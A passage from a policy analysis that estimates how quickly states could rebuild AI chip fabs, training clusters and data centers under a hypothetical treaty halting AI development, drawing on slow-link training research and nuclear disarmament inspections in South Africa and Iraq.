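The Chemical Weapons Convention requires that a converted weapons plant be no easier to convert back than a comparable civilian plant. A fab that switched from AI chips to phone processors would easily meet that standard, but only because any other fab making phone processors could switch to AI chips just as fast.

Fabs are already switching production from smartphone chips to AI chips for commercial reasons. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips would yield about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips, if enough memory and packaging were available. To switch, a fab needs new masks and some adjustments, but it uses the same lithography machines.

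Memory has a similar problem at the wafer stage, since the makers of ordinary memory also make HBM. The steps that stack HBM and join it to a processor are more specialized. An agreement could scrap the equipment for these steps and leave most of the electronics industry intact, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention singles out reactors and filling machines. But packaging capacity has grown quickly, so this might delay a restart by only several months to a year.

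Conversion would delay rebuilding longer if the owner also destroyed the fab's EUV machines. The fab could then make only older kinds of chips, and a state that wanted the newest ones would first have to obtain new machines. The building would still help that state rebuild. According to an analyst quoted by LaPedus in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, a shortage of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, is currently holding up new fabs and memory plants, and TSMC is converting some 28-nanometer capacity in Taiwan to 3 nanometers.

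### How fast a mothballed fab could restart

No state has mothballed its leading fabs under an agreement, so the best evidence of how long restarting them would take comes from accidents. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at a large memory plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, disrupted production for about a month. Contaminated materials disrupted that plant and another for several weeks in early 2022. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, lost power in the winter storm of February 2021 and needed about six weeks to return to near-normal output. After a fire in March 2021, the Japanese chipmaker Renesas restarted its Naka fab in four weeks but needed three months to regain its earlier production level.

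These fabs had their staff on site and suppliers ready to help, and none was a leading-edge fab full of EUV machines. One to three months is therefore about the fastest restart to expect. Making the first chips takes another four months, so a carefully maintained fab could deliver after five to seven months. That is far less than the 16 months assumed in the earlier estimates for closed fabs, so mothballing adds much less warning time if owners keep their fabs in good condition.

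The machines' condition would depend heavily on ASML. Even with constant servicing, an EUV machine is out of action about a tenth of the time. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025 from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. An agreement could ban this work on mothballed machines. After several years without it, the owner would probably need ASML's engineers and many new parts, and other states would have a good chance of noticing the effort. Restarting the machines might then take more than sixteen months, but nobody has tried to revive an EUV fab after a decade.

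### Destroying fabs and the companies that equip them

Krueger's proposal to dismantle the AI supply chain would eliminate the fabs entirely. Patel estimates that a new fab takes two to three years to build. Production takes another four months, so the first chips would arrive after roughly two and a half to three and a half years. Building in an unfamiliar place can take longer. TSMC postponed its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers, according to Enki AI's *TSMC Semiconductor Capacity, 15% Price Hike on 3 nm Chips*.

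The state could order machines while it was building, so their delivery time would not necessarily add to the total. SK Hynix's record order of about $8 billion, reported in April 2026, covers deliveries through the end of 2027 (TechInsights, *SK Hynix's $8 Billion Bet*, 2026). At current prices, that is 20 to 27 machines. New customers would wait longer, because demand already exceeds what ASML can supply in 2027 and 2028 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). A government in an emergency could take machines meant for other customers, but replacing all 300 would still take about three to five years at ASML's current and planned production rates.

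If states also closed ASML and its main suppliers, rebuilding would take much longer. The light source for ASML's machines comes from San Diego and another major component comes from Connecticut, while European suppliers make the optics and the stage that moves the wafer. Each component has its own chain of specialized suppliers, few of which make parts that could quickly replace another's.

China's attempt to build an EUV machine gives some idea of how long rebuilding would take. China has a prototype and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. That is ten to twelve years after American pressure on the Netherlands began in 2018. ASML's former engineers would know far more at the start than China's did, so they might need only half as long. But China has been able to take parts from old ASML machines, which nobody could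 do if states had destroyed them all.

The table gives the wait for new AI chips after a decision to restart. Building a cluster from them would take about five more months.

| Measure | Wait for the first new AI chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored production | None | Fabs are running |
| Ceiling on AI chips | None, and about 4 months to regain the old output | Production time |
| Halt to new EUV machines | None | Existing machines are enough |
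| Ban on AI chips, with phone production continuing | About 4 months, or up to about a year if packaging lines are gone | Production time, growth of packaging |
| Well-kept mothballed fabs | 5 to 7 months | Recovery from accidents |
| Neglected mothballed fabs | Probably more than a year | No direct evidence |
| Destroyed fabs, with toolmakers still in business | 2.5 to 3.5 years | Construction times |
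| Destroyed fabs and toolmakers | Perhaps 5 to 12 years | China's EUV project |

The last two rows assume that no other fab could make usable AI chips, which is true only if the agreement also covers older technology.

### The way around EUV

Before EUV, fabs printed their finest patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Fabs can expose the same layer several times to print finer details than one exposure allows.

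Nvidia made its A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, without EUV. The A100 runs at about a third of the H100's speed, so matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s takes about 317,000 A100s. That requires a lot of chips and electricity, but a large state could manage it. If every EUV machine were destroyed, a state with DUV fabs could therefore still produce slower AI chips after about four months, if it had the designs and masks ready.

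DUV machines are also more common. ASML expects to be able to build about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, twice as many as EUV machines, and fabs worldwide use them to make chips for cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

China already depends on this route because it cannot buy EUV machines. It began producing its own immersion machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the target at about five a year. The leading Chinese model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). China is doing much better at making the machines that etch and deposit material.

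Its EUV project is further behind. The prototype was finished in early 2025 and can generate EUV light, but it had made no working chips by that December, according to a Reuters report summarized by TrendForce (2025). It still had made none in August 2026, James found. The mirrors are one of the main obstacles, because only Zeiss can make them precisely enough (TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*). In October a Shanghai startup showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source (Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*), while ASML's production machines use several hundred watts. The startup expects mass production in three to five years, according to InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026).

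*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) seems right about the gap for now, but the gap matters less for an agreement that lasts decades. If the rest of the world gave up EUV machines while China kept developing its own, China could eventually have the only ones. So any agreement that destroyed toolmaking capacity would have to stop the Chinese project too.

### A ban on finer processes

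The obvious response is to ban all chips made with processes finer than some limit. The MIRI draft already uses 28 nanometers to define advanced chips, but only to restrict sales to states outside the agreement. Members could keep making and trading advanced chips for other purposes.

A worldwide ban on chip processes finer than 28 nanometers would seriously weaken AI hardware. Google's first AI chip, made with a 28-nanometer process, performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a twentieth of what an H100 can do. It could run models but was not designed to train them. Newer designs would perform better on the same process, so the loss might be smaller than twentyfold.

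The ban would affect nearly everyone who uses a computer. iPhone processors moved beyond 28 nanometers in 2014, and so have those in most servers and laptops. The ban would also be fairly easy to reverse if fabs kept their immersion machines, since these can print much finer chips with repeated exposures. One proposal from an online discussion would therefore stop the production of both DUV and EUV machines and shut down the existing ones over several years. Of all the proposals, this one would lengthen rebuilding the most, but it is the least likely to find support.

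### Who would bear the cost

The Netherlands would lose the most from a halt to new EUV machines. About 65 machines at $300 million to $400 million each would bring in €17 billion to €23 billion, or about 40 to 50 percent of the €43 billion to €45 billion in sales that ASML expects for 2026. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML made a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter.

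Taiwan would suffer most from closing fabs, because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. TSMC plans to invest $56 billion to $60 billion in 2026, and LaPedus quotes an analyst who expects it to invest $100 billion in 2028. Much of that money would be wasted if the fabs closed soon after they opened. Many Taiwanese also believe that the world's dependence on their fabs helps protect them from a Chinese attack, so financial compensation might not be enough.

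In South Korea, the burden would fall on SK Hynix and Samsung, which together with the American company Micron dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI notes that TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are now the three most valuable companies in Asia that are not state-owned. Japan has a smaller share of leading-edge production, but its companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals and the machines that apply them.

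Milder measures would cost less than these figures. If an agreement capped only AI chips, TSMC could sell some of the freed wafers to phone and laptop companies that are now short of them. It probably could not sell them all at the same price, because those markets are growing slowly.

None of these four economies would have a vote on the MIRI draft's initial Executive Council. Scher and colleagues suggest treating Taiwan as it is treated for nuclear inspections, which it accepts through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA even though it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This approach would solve the diplomatic problem of Taiwan's status, but it would give Taiwan no obvious reason to let two other governments close its largest industry.

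### What inspectors could check

EUV machines are well suited to being counted under an arms control agreement. There are about a tenth as many of them as there were missiles under the INF Treaty, and ASML knows where it delivered each one. A standard machine draws up to 1,170 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware, and needs so much height that companies usually put it in a new building, according to eeNews Europe. Inspectors could visit every machine within weeks and check its serial number against ASML's records. When crews destroyed a machine, inspectors would want to see its mirrors broken, since the mirrors seem to be the hardest part to replace.

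Checking what a running fab makes is harder. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognize AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. The memory is attached only at the packaging stage, so inspectors at the fab would have to look at the processor's design. They could examine the masks before use, but chip companies guard their designs, so a dispute like the one over X-rays at Votkinsk would be likely.

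A fab could also hide working processors by overstating how many on each wafer are defective. If 80 of every 100 work and the fab reports only 70, it can hide one eighth of its good processors. Under a ceiling of 8 million H100-equivalents a year, the hidden processors would number more than a million, enough for eleven clusters of 100,000. Inspectors would have to test rejected processors or watch their destruction. They would also have to track HBM and packaging, because the hidden processors would be of little use without them.

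A complete fab would be hard to hide because of its size, power use and need for special equipment. Toolmaking is easier to hide. China's EUV prototype was finished in early 2025, and the public learned of it only that December, though intelligence agencies may have known earlier. The teams that built it worked in isolation from each other in a classified laboratory in Shenzhen and bought parts through middlemen.

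## Dismantling clusters and data centers

A government that refuses to shred its chips or close its fabs could still take apart the clusters that make the chips useful for training. Crews could remove the network between chips, split large sites into small ones, or take out the transformers and cooling equipment. Some of these measures leave the chips free to do other work, so they cost less than destroying the chips. They also delay rebuilding less, and better methods of training over slow links have shortened that delay further.

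### Why training needs fast links

During training, a model processes a batch of text, and the chips calculate how to adjust each weight to improve the model's predictions. Engineers call these adjustments gradients. The chips apply them and start on the next batch. DeepSeek-V3 went through about 235,000 batches, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

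Engineers divide this work among chips in several ways at once. Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describe the main ones:

- Data parallelism: Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. The groups exchange gradients after every batch.
- Pipeline parallelism: Each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next group.
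- Tensor parallelism: Several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and combine their results inside every layer. This takes the fastest links, so engineers keep it within one server.
- Expert parallelism: Many current models contain hundreds of small subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few of them for any given word. Different chips hold different experts.

The more chips a training run uses, the more data they have to move each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this makes runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP inefficient if they have to finish within three months.

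### A trillion-weight model on one cluster

JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, illustrates how much data chips exchange during training. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how a European consortium adapted it to train a model with 952 billion weights. Each server has four chips, each about as fast as an H100. Chips within a server exchange data at 1,200 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in each direction, but each chip has only about 200 Gb/s between servers. One copy of the model takes up 384 chips. At first each chip processed 90 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Software changes, including one that removed much of the traffic between chips, raised this to about 1,300.

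Suppose two groups of 384 chips train together, and each group processes 15 million tokens per batch. That takes 30 seconds. Each group then has to send gradients for all 952 billion weights, which come to 1.9 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and receive the same amount. If the chips wait during the exchange, the share of time they spend computing is

30 seconds / (30 seconds + data / bandwidth)

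| Connection between the two groups | Time for one exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 76,800 Gb/s (all 384 chips' links) | 0.2 seconds | 99% |
| 25 Gb/s (the MIRI draft's limit for separate sites) | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 1 Gb/s (a fast home connection) | 4 hours | 0.2% |
| 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) | 176 days | Almost none |

Engineers can send data while the chips are computing, which would hide the 0.2 seconds but not the ten minutes.

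Cutting the connection between only two groups would reduce training speed by at most half, because either group could train the whole model alone. At the speed Simpson reports, one group would need about four months to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and 32 years to complete a run a hundred times larger. Removing the network therefore slows a state only if the remaining groups are small relative to the training run.

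### Removing switches and capping group size

The simplest way to break up a cluster is to remove the switches, optical cables and transceivers (the plugs that turn electrical signals into light) between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes groups of 128 chips, with fast links within each group and a connection of only 1 Mb/s to anything outside it.

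The proposal relies on the fact that training a model requires far more bandwidth than running it. When Meta trained the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, each group of 128 chips finished a batch in 6.2 seconds and had to exchange gradients at about 1,050 Gb/s. A group of the same size running the finished model would take in about 0.7 Mb/s of text, more than a million times less.

A group of 128 H100s has 10 terabytes of memory, enough to run a model with several trillion weights, so the chips could still be used to answer questions and write code. Scientific simulations spread over thousands of chips would need faster connections, as would services that handle video.

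Loading Llama 3.1 at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days, so the proposal includes a switch that briefly restores full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could exchange gradients during these periods, but the groups would process about 28,000 batches between exchanges. In published experiments, groups have trained without exchanging gradients for up to about 500 batches with little loss.

Inspectors could check the cables by eye and leave cameras behind, without seeing any code or data. They would also have to look for hidden radios, since a link as fast as a 5G phone's might be enough for training. The proposal suggests enclosing each group in a metal cage to block signals. Satellites and power meters would not help, because a cluster without its switches looks the same from above and its chips can draw as much power as before.

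*Mechanisms* concedes that a state could easily reverse this measure. If the parts are in a storeroom, technicians could probably reconnect a site within weeks. If crews have destroyed them, the state would need new switches and several transceivers per chip. Delivery times for these parts vary with demand, but xAI built all of Colossus, including the network for its first 100,000 chips, in four months. A state whose suppliers were still in business could probably replace a network at least as fast.

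The next table shows how much training a state could do inside a single group, at half the chips' theoretical speed.

| Largest permitted group, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 128 | 6 months | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks |

Two recent training runs suggest that a cap on chips per group would have to be low. Marin 535B, an openly developed model, was due to finish its main training on December 1, 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026) reports that the plan called for 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over about three months, on 11 Nvidia racks of 72 chips each. Trinity Large, with 400 billion weights, took a month to train on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips,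 according to Sirovatka (2026), in *Trinity Large & torchtitan*. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both runs exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling, but a cap of 1,000 chips per group would have allowed Marin's, which was planned for 792.

### Sites that only run finished models

Governments could also let large sites keep operating on condition that they only run approved models (inference). AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors stationed at data centers could confirm that crews had refitted them for this. Inspectors could also limit the network and repeat a sample of the site's calculations to check that an approved model produced them. Lui (2026) discusses repeating calculations in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, and supports such work but doesn't want researchers and governments to rely on it alone.

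This measure would preserve most of today's AI services. If the restrictions are only in software, it adds almost nothing to the rebuild time, because the state can delete them when it leaves the agreement. Chips that could run models but not train them would add more time, since a state would have to replace them before it could train, but *Mechanisms* lists them among the technologies that still need development.

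Power meters could show how heavily a site is being used, but probably not what for. According to *Mechanisms*, it is difficult to tell training from other work by power use if a state is trying to disguise the training.

### Breaking up large sites

Splitting a large data center into smaller ones does little to slow training if fast fiber connects them. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights on 3,072 chips, first at one site and then across two sites about 1,000 kilometers apart. The two-site run was more than 96 percent as fast. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would be large enough for nearly 600,000 H100s.

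Satellites could confirm that a state had divided its chips among smaller buildings, but not how much data passed between those buildings. Inspectors would have to measure the traffic on every cable leaving each site. The owners would lose little, since chips in small data centers can run models as well as chips in large ones. Reconnecting the sites would take only days if the fiber was still in the ground.

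Breaking sites into hundreds of pieces would slow training more, but it would undo the consolidation that makes inspection easier under the MIRI draft.

### Removing power and cooling equipment

Without power and cooling, the chips can't run, so this measure costs owners as much income as cold storage does. It might still be the most realistic option for an agreement signed soon. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a blog post by David (in Somerville) (2026), argues that the tools for checking what chips are doing aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down.

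Partial dismantling would leave each site with a smaller power supply. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, including cooling, so an owner left with a single 14-megawatt connection could run about 10,000 of them. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a milder measure that would limit only how many gigawatts of new data centers the United States and China could add, leaving all existing clusters running.

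Outsiders can check these measures far more easily than changes to a network. A sealed meter on the power line would show whether a site was running. Satellites can see transformers and cooling towers being removed and measure the heat a large site gives off. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, satellites can also see most transmission lines, and burying the lines would be slow, expensive and conspicuous.

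A state could avoid transmission lines by generating power at a hidden site, such as one inside a mountain. According to calculations on the same page, diesel generators would need about one tank truck of fuel a day for 10,000 advanced chips, and 20 a day for 200,000. Other states might overlook one truck a day at a military base, but probably not 20. A gas pipeline or a nuclear reactor would avoid the trucks, but either would take longer to build and would also attract attention.

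Power equipment takes longer to replace than network equipment, at least for ordinary buyers. In 2025, they typically waited two to three years for a large transformer, and manufacturers of large gas turbines were quoting delivery dates near the end of the decade. Buyers spend most of this time waiting in a queue, which is long partly because of demand from data centers. After a halt, manufacturers would have fewer orders, and transformers meant for canceled data centers would sit unused.

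A government in a hurry could also take power equipment from other sites. Epoch AI compares the largest planned data centers with aluminum smelters, and Bahrain's smelter draws 1.6 gigawatts. Closing a smelter of that size would free enough power for eleven clusters of 100,000 H100s, which the state could place next to the existing power connection. xAI used mobile gas turbines at Colossus instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a state that buys power equipment commercially, but a determined government might need only several months.

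### How far training over slow links has come

The main technical objection to all the network measures is that training no longer needs such fast links. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many batches before exchanging anything with the others. The groups then combine their changes and continue from a shared model. With up to 500 batches between exchanges, they send up to 500 times less data.

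The newest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also lets the chips keep computing while they send data. It divides the model into 24 fragments and sends one after each batch. A group of chips that breaks down or falls behind doesn't hold up the others. With eight groups and models of up to 9 billion weights, the method matched the benchmark results of ordinary training.

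*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports using its method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gb/s for ordinary training. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for models trained the ordinary way.

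*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run over the public internet. Unvetted volunteers each contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each group of chips trained for 20 minutes, compressed its changes more than 146-fold, and spent 70 seconds exchanging them. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023.

| Run | Weights | Connection | Efficiency |
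|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Internet, up to 14 groups | 82% of time spent computing |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Internet, up to 20 groups, 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Google's four-region run (2026) | 12 billion | 2 to 5 Gb/s | Over 20 times as fast as ordinary training on the same links |

The MIRI draft's threshold of 25 Gb/s would not catch such training by itself, since all of Covenant's connections together carried only about 12 Gb/s. The draft also counts machines as one cluster if they are networked to work on a task together, which would cover a run like Covenant's. But to apply that rule, inspectors would have to find out what the machines were doing, and they might not be watching groups slightly smaller than Covenant's, each of which would be below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The run used about half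 of the 10^24 FLOP that the draft allows, so it would have needed approval but would not have been banned for its size.

A limit of 1 Mb/s is much harder to work around. *Mechanisms* finds that even if a cheater exchanged data 100 times less often and compressed it 100-fold, training would still be about 100 times slower. With the same reductions, the two JUPITER groups would spend 95 percent of their time computing if connected at 1 Gb/s, but only 2 percent at 1 Mb/s.

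The limit applies only while inspectors are there to enforce it. A state that expelled them could connect its groups with ordinary internet equipment, perhaps within two weeks, and start training while it waited for a proper network. The remaining obstacle would be the extra computation needed to train across separate groups. Epoch AI estimates from earlier DiLoCo results that training across eight groups takes 1.5 times as much computation, and extrapolates to 6 times for 10,000 groups. By the same extrapolation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s divided into groups of 128 would need about 3.7 times as much, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 12 weeks instead of a little over three.

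The true penalty could be smaller, since Douillard and colleagues found almost none with eight groups, or larger, since such a run would use about 200 times as much computation as Covenant-72B and nearly 40 times as many groups. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet could work at frontier scale, and mainly doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips, which would not be a problem for a government that already owned them.

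Small groups of chips limit the size of the model, because each group has to hold a complete copy. Training often takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so 128 H100s can train a model with roughly 640 billion weights, and 16 can train one with roughly 80 billion. The company Pluralis has partly avoided this limit by splitting a single model's layers among computers connected over the internet, but so far only for a model with 8 billion weights.

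### Reinforcement learning needs even less

Developers now do a growing part of training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score best. Most of the work is generating text, which a site restricted to running finished models can do. The INTELLECT-2 run trained a 32-billion-weight model this way, using more than 800 machines connected over the internet. The chips that generated text supplied four times as much computation as those that updated the weights.

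The generating chips usually need a copy of the model no more than two to five updates old. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, sending a new copy takes nearly two hours at 1 Gb/s and 75 days at 1 Mb/s. If full-speed connections were available only once every two days, a cheater could make about five updates in that time, so 500 updates would take 200 days. Sending only compressed changes would be faster. Network limits can slow reinforcement learning while inspectors enforce them, but once enforcement ends, they would delay it less than they would delay other training.

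### How much warning dismantling adds

The next table estimates the months needed to restore a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. It uses xAI's four months as the fastest time to replace a network or a power supply, and two years for power equipment bought through normal orders. As before, installing chips takes five months, and closed fabs need 16 months to deliver their first chips.

| What crews removed from the site | Chips left in place | Chips in cold storage elsewhere | All chips shredded, fabs closed |
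|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0 | 5 | 21 |
| Network, kept in a storeroom | Under 1 | 5 | 21 |
| Network, destroyed | Up to 4 | 5 to 9 | 21 |
| Power and cooling equipment, destroyed | 4 to 24 | 9 to 29 | 21 to 29 |

If the chips stay in place, destroying the network gives other states less warning than the table suggests. A state that left the agreement could start training over slow links after two weeks and finish a 10^26 FLOP run about 14 weeks after leaving, compared with a little over three weeks if its network were intact. Other states would gain about eleven weeks, or less if slow-link methods keep improving. Destroying the power equipment would gain them at least four months, and the rebuilding would be visible from space for most of that time.

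Moving the chips to cold storage as well adds the five months of installation, and the broken seals would reveal a restart early.

If the chips are gone and the fabs are closed, the state can rebuild its power supply while it waits for new chips. Stripping the site of power equipment then adds time only if replacing that equipment takes longer than the 16-month wait for chips. Replacement would take longer if the state had to wait its turn for transformers, but not if it could take them from a smelter.

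## How South Africa, Iraq and Libya gave up whole weapons programs

South Africa, Iraq and Libya each gave up a whole nuclear weapons program, including its factories, whereas removing a cluster's network or power supply disables only one part of an AI program. South Africa disarmed by choice, Iraq after losing a war, and Libya in a deal with the United States and Britain. Inspectors then looked for anything left over. In each case, getting rid of the known equipment was easier than establishing that there was no more of it.

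### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for mining, and turned it into a weapons program in 1974. By November 1989 it had six finished bombs and the core of a seventh, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The bombs used a simple gun-type design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each contained 50 to 60 kilograms of HEU, all of it from one pilot enrichment plant.

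The plant closed in February 1990, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled the same month. Armscor, the state arms company, took them apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. The last of it arrived on September 6, 1991, ten days before South Africa's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect. Inspectors therefore found a stock of HEU, but South Africa did not tell them it had come from bombs.

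On March 17, 1993, de Klerk ordered the destruction of the weapons program's documents. Staff finished on March 23, and the next day he told parliament that the bombs had existed. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government had feared that disclosing the program earlier would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

### Checking the uranium against the plant's records

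The IAEA had missed the dismantling, so it had to work out how much HEU South Africa had ever made and compare that with what was in storage. The U-235 that enters an enrichment plant has to come out again, either in the product or in the waste. With the same symbols as in the Iranian calculation, where x is the share of U-235,

F × x of feed = P × x of product + W × x of waste

The difficulty is that much of the U-235 ends up in the waste. In the Iranian example, 6.7 tonnes of natural uranium contain about 48 kilograms of U-235, and only half of that ends up in the 27 kilograms of bomb material. Suppose a plant made 400 kilograms of HEU this way, and its waste contained 0.30 percent U-235 instead of the recorded 0.35 percent. The plant could have made another 55 kilograms of HEU, enough for a seventh complete South African bomb.

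In 1992 the inspectors' calculation for the pilot plant did not balance. They went through thousands of records of when the plant had run and been shut down, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to its gas mixture and building materials. They also used the records to make a second estimate, based on how much the plant could have produced while running. In September 1993 the IAEA considered it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of HEU was consistent with both estimates. It had given lower priority to a second plant, designed to make low-enriched uranium, and had not yet resolved a similar discrepancy there.

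The inspectors checked the bombs by comparing serial numbers on the surviving parts with logbooks from the production line. Nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first bomb, which was a demonstration device, or how much natural and depleted uranium was used in experiments. The agency confirmed the dismantlement on August 19, 1994, according to South African History Online.

One of the inspectors' tests for whether a part had been destroyed was that restoring it would take at least as long and cost at least as much as designing or building a new one. They applied much the same standard to two shafts drilled for underground nuclear tests in the Kalahari desert, which crews filled with sand and plugged with reinforced concrete. Like the conversion test for chemical plants, this standard sets no minimum rebuild time. Ordinary machine tools from the program went to commercial users after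 decontamination.

### The uranium South Africa kept

South Africa kept the HEU, under IAEA inspection. It has never published the exact amount, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* puts the current stock between 100 and 1,000 kilograms, enough for about two to twenty gun-type bombs at 50 to 60 kilograms each.

The stock matters because South Africa had to wait for highly enriched uranium (HEU) to build its first bomb. It had a complete gun device, apart from the HEU, by mid-1977, but the plant did not make enough HEU for one bomb until the second half of 1979. The first bomb was ready that November. The IAEA report does not estimate how long a restart would take. With the uranium already in storage, South Africa would mainly have had to cast new cores and build new guns, which would presumably have taken far less than the eight years between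 the first research and the first bomb.

Blending South Africa's highly enriched uranium down to reactor fuel would have considerably lengthened the time needed to rebuild its weapons, because the country no longer has an enrichment plant. The uranium is in storage instead, so the delay depends partly on inspectors noticing if it is removed. The same would be true of AI chips kept under seal.

### Iraq under Resolution 687

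Iraq had no nuclear bomb when it lost the Gulf War in early 1991, but it had a large secret program to build one. According to Physics Today, Iraqi officials said they decided to enrich uranium in secret after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. Their main method was electromagnetic separation, which uses huge magnets to sort uranium atoms by mass. Iraq was also developing centrifuges and had built a site, Al Atheer, to develop and produce the weapons.

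UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, gave Iraq 15 days to declare its nuclear equipment and material, which the IAEA would then destroy, remove or render harmless. The terms were stricter than South Africa's. Iraq became the only country forbidden to possess highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium (Albright, 1997, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*).

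Iraq's first declaration omitted Al Atheer and all its main enrichment sites. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a compilation of the agency's reports, Iraqi crews buried magnets and other equipment, then dug them up and drove them from site to site. While guards held inspectors at the front gate of one military camp, a convoy left by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed it. In September 1991 inspectors seized a large collection of documents. Iraqi officials took most of it back for six hours and removed the papers on weapons design, but the inspectors had secured enough to prove that Al Atheer was built for nuclear weapons work, which Iraq admitted on October 21.

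The IAEA then had more than 50,000 square meters of floor space blown up at Al Atheer and the other sites. It also destroyed or disabled more than 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys. At the Tuwaitha research center, workers poured concrete into the sealed cabinets used for handling radioactive material, as photographs in the IAEA Bulletin (1992) show. Most of this work was finished by November 1992, and the last HEU, in used reactor fuel, left Iraq in February 1994.

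### What Iraq disclosed in 1995

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government, presumably expecting him to talk, released a great deal of information it had withheld for four years, particularly on centrifuges and the explosive part of the bomb. Iraq had said it abandoned its nuclear program in April 1991, but it had been hiding documents, materials and equipment until at least August 1995.

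The disclosures did not reveal another site like Al Atheer. After 1992 the IAEA found only a small number of forbidden items, most of which Iraq handed over after Kamel fled. The demolition had therefore been nearly complete for three years by the time of the disclosures, even though the inspectors' account of the program was still missing large parts.

By then the IAEA had moved to long-term monitoring, which was fully operational from August 1994. Inspectors made mostly unannounced visits, questioned staff at work, tested rivers and lakes, and flew radiation detectors over the country. In the year to August 1998 they carried out 473 inspections at about 180 locations, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998). Iraq also needed permission to move monitored equipment or change the use of a monitored building.

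The monitoring depended on Iraq's cooperation, most of which Iraq suspended on August 5, 1998. The inspectors left on December 16, shortly before American and British airstrikes. By then the IAEA had eliminated all of Iraq's known physical capacity to make nuclear weapons, according to an agency report reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

### How long Iraq would have needed to restart

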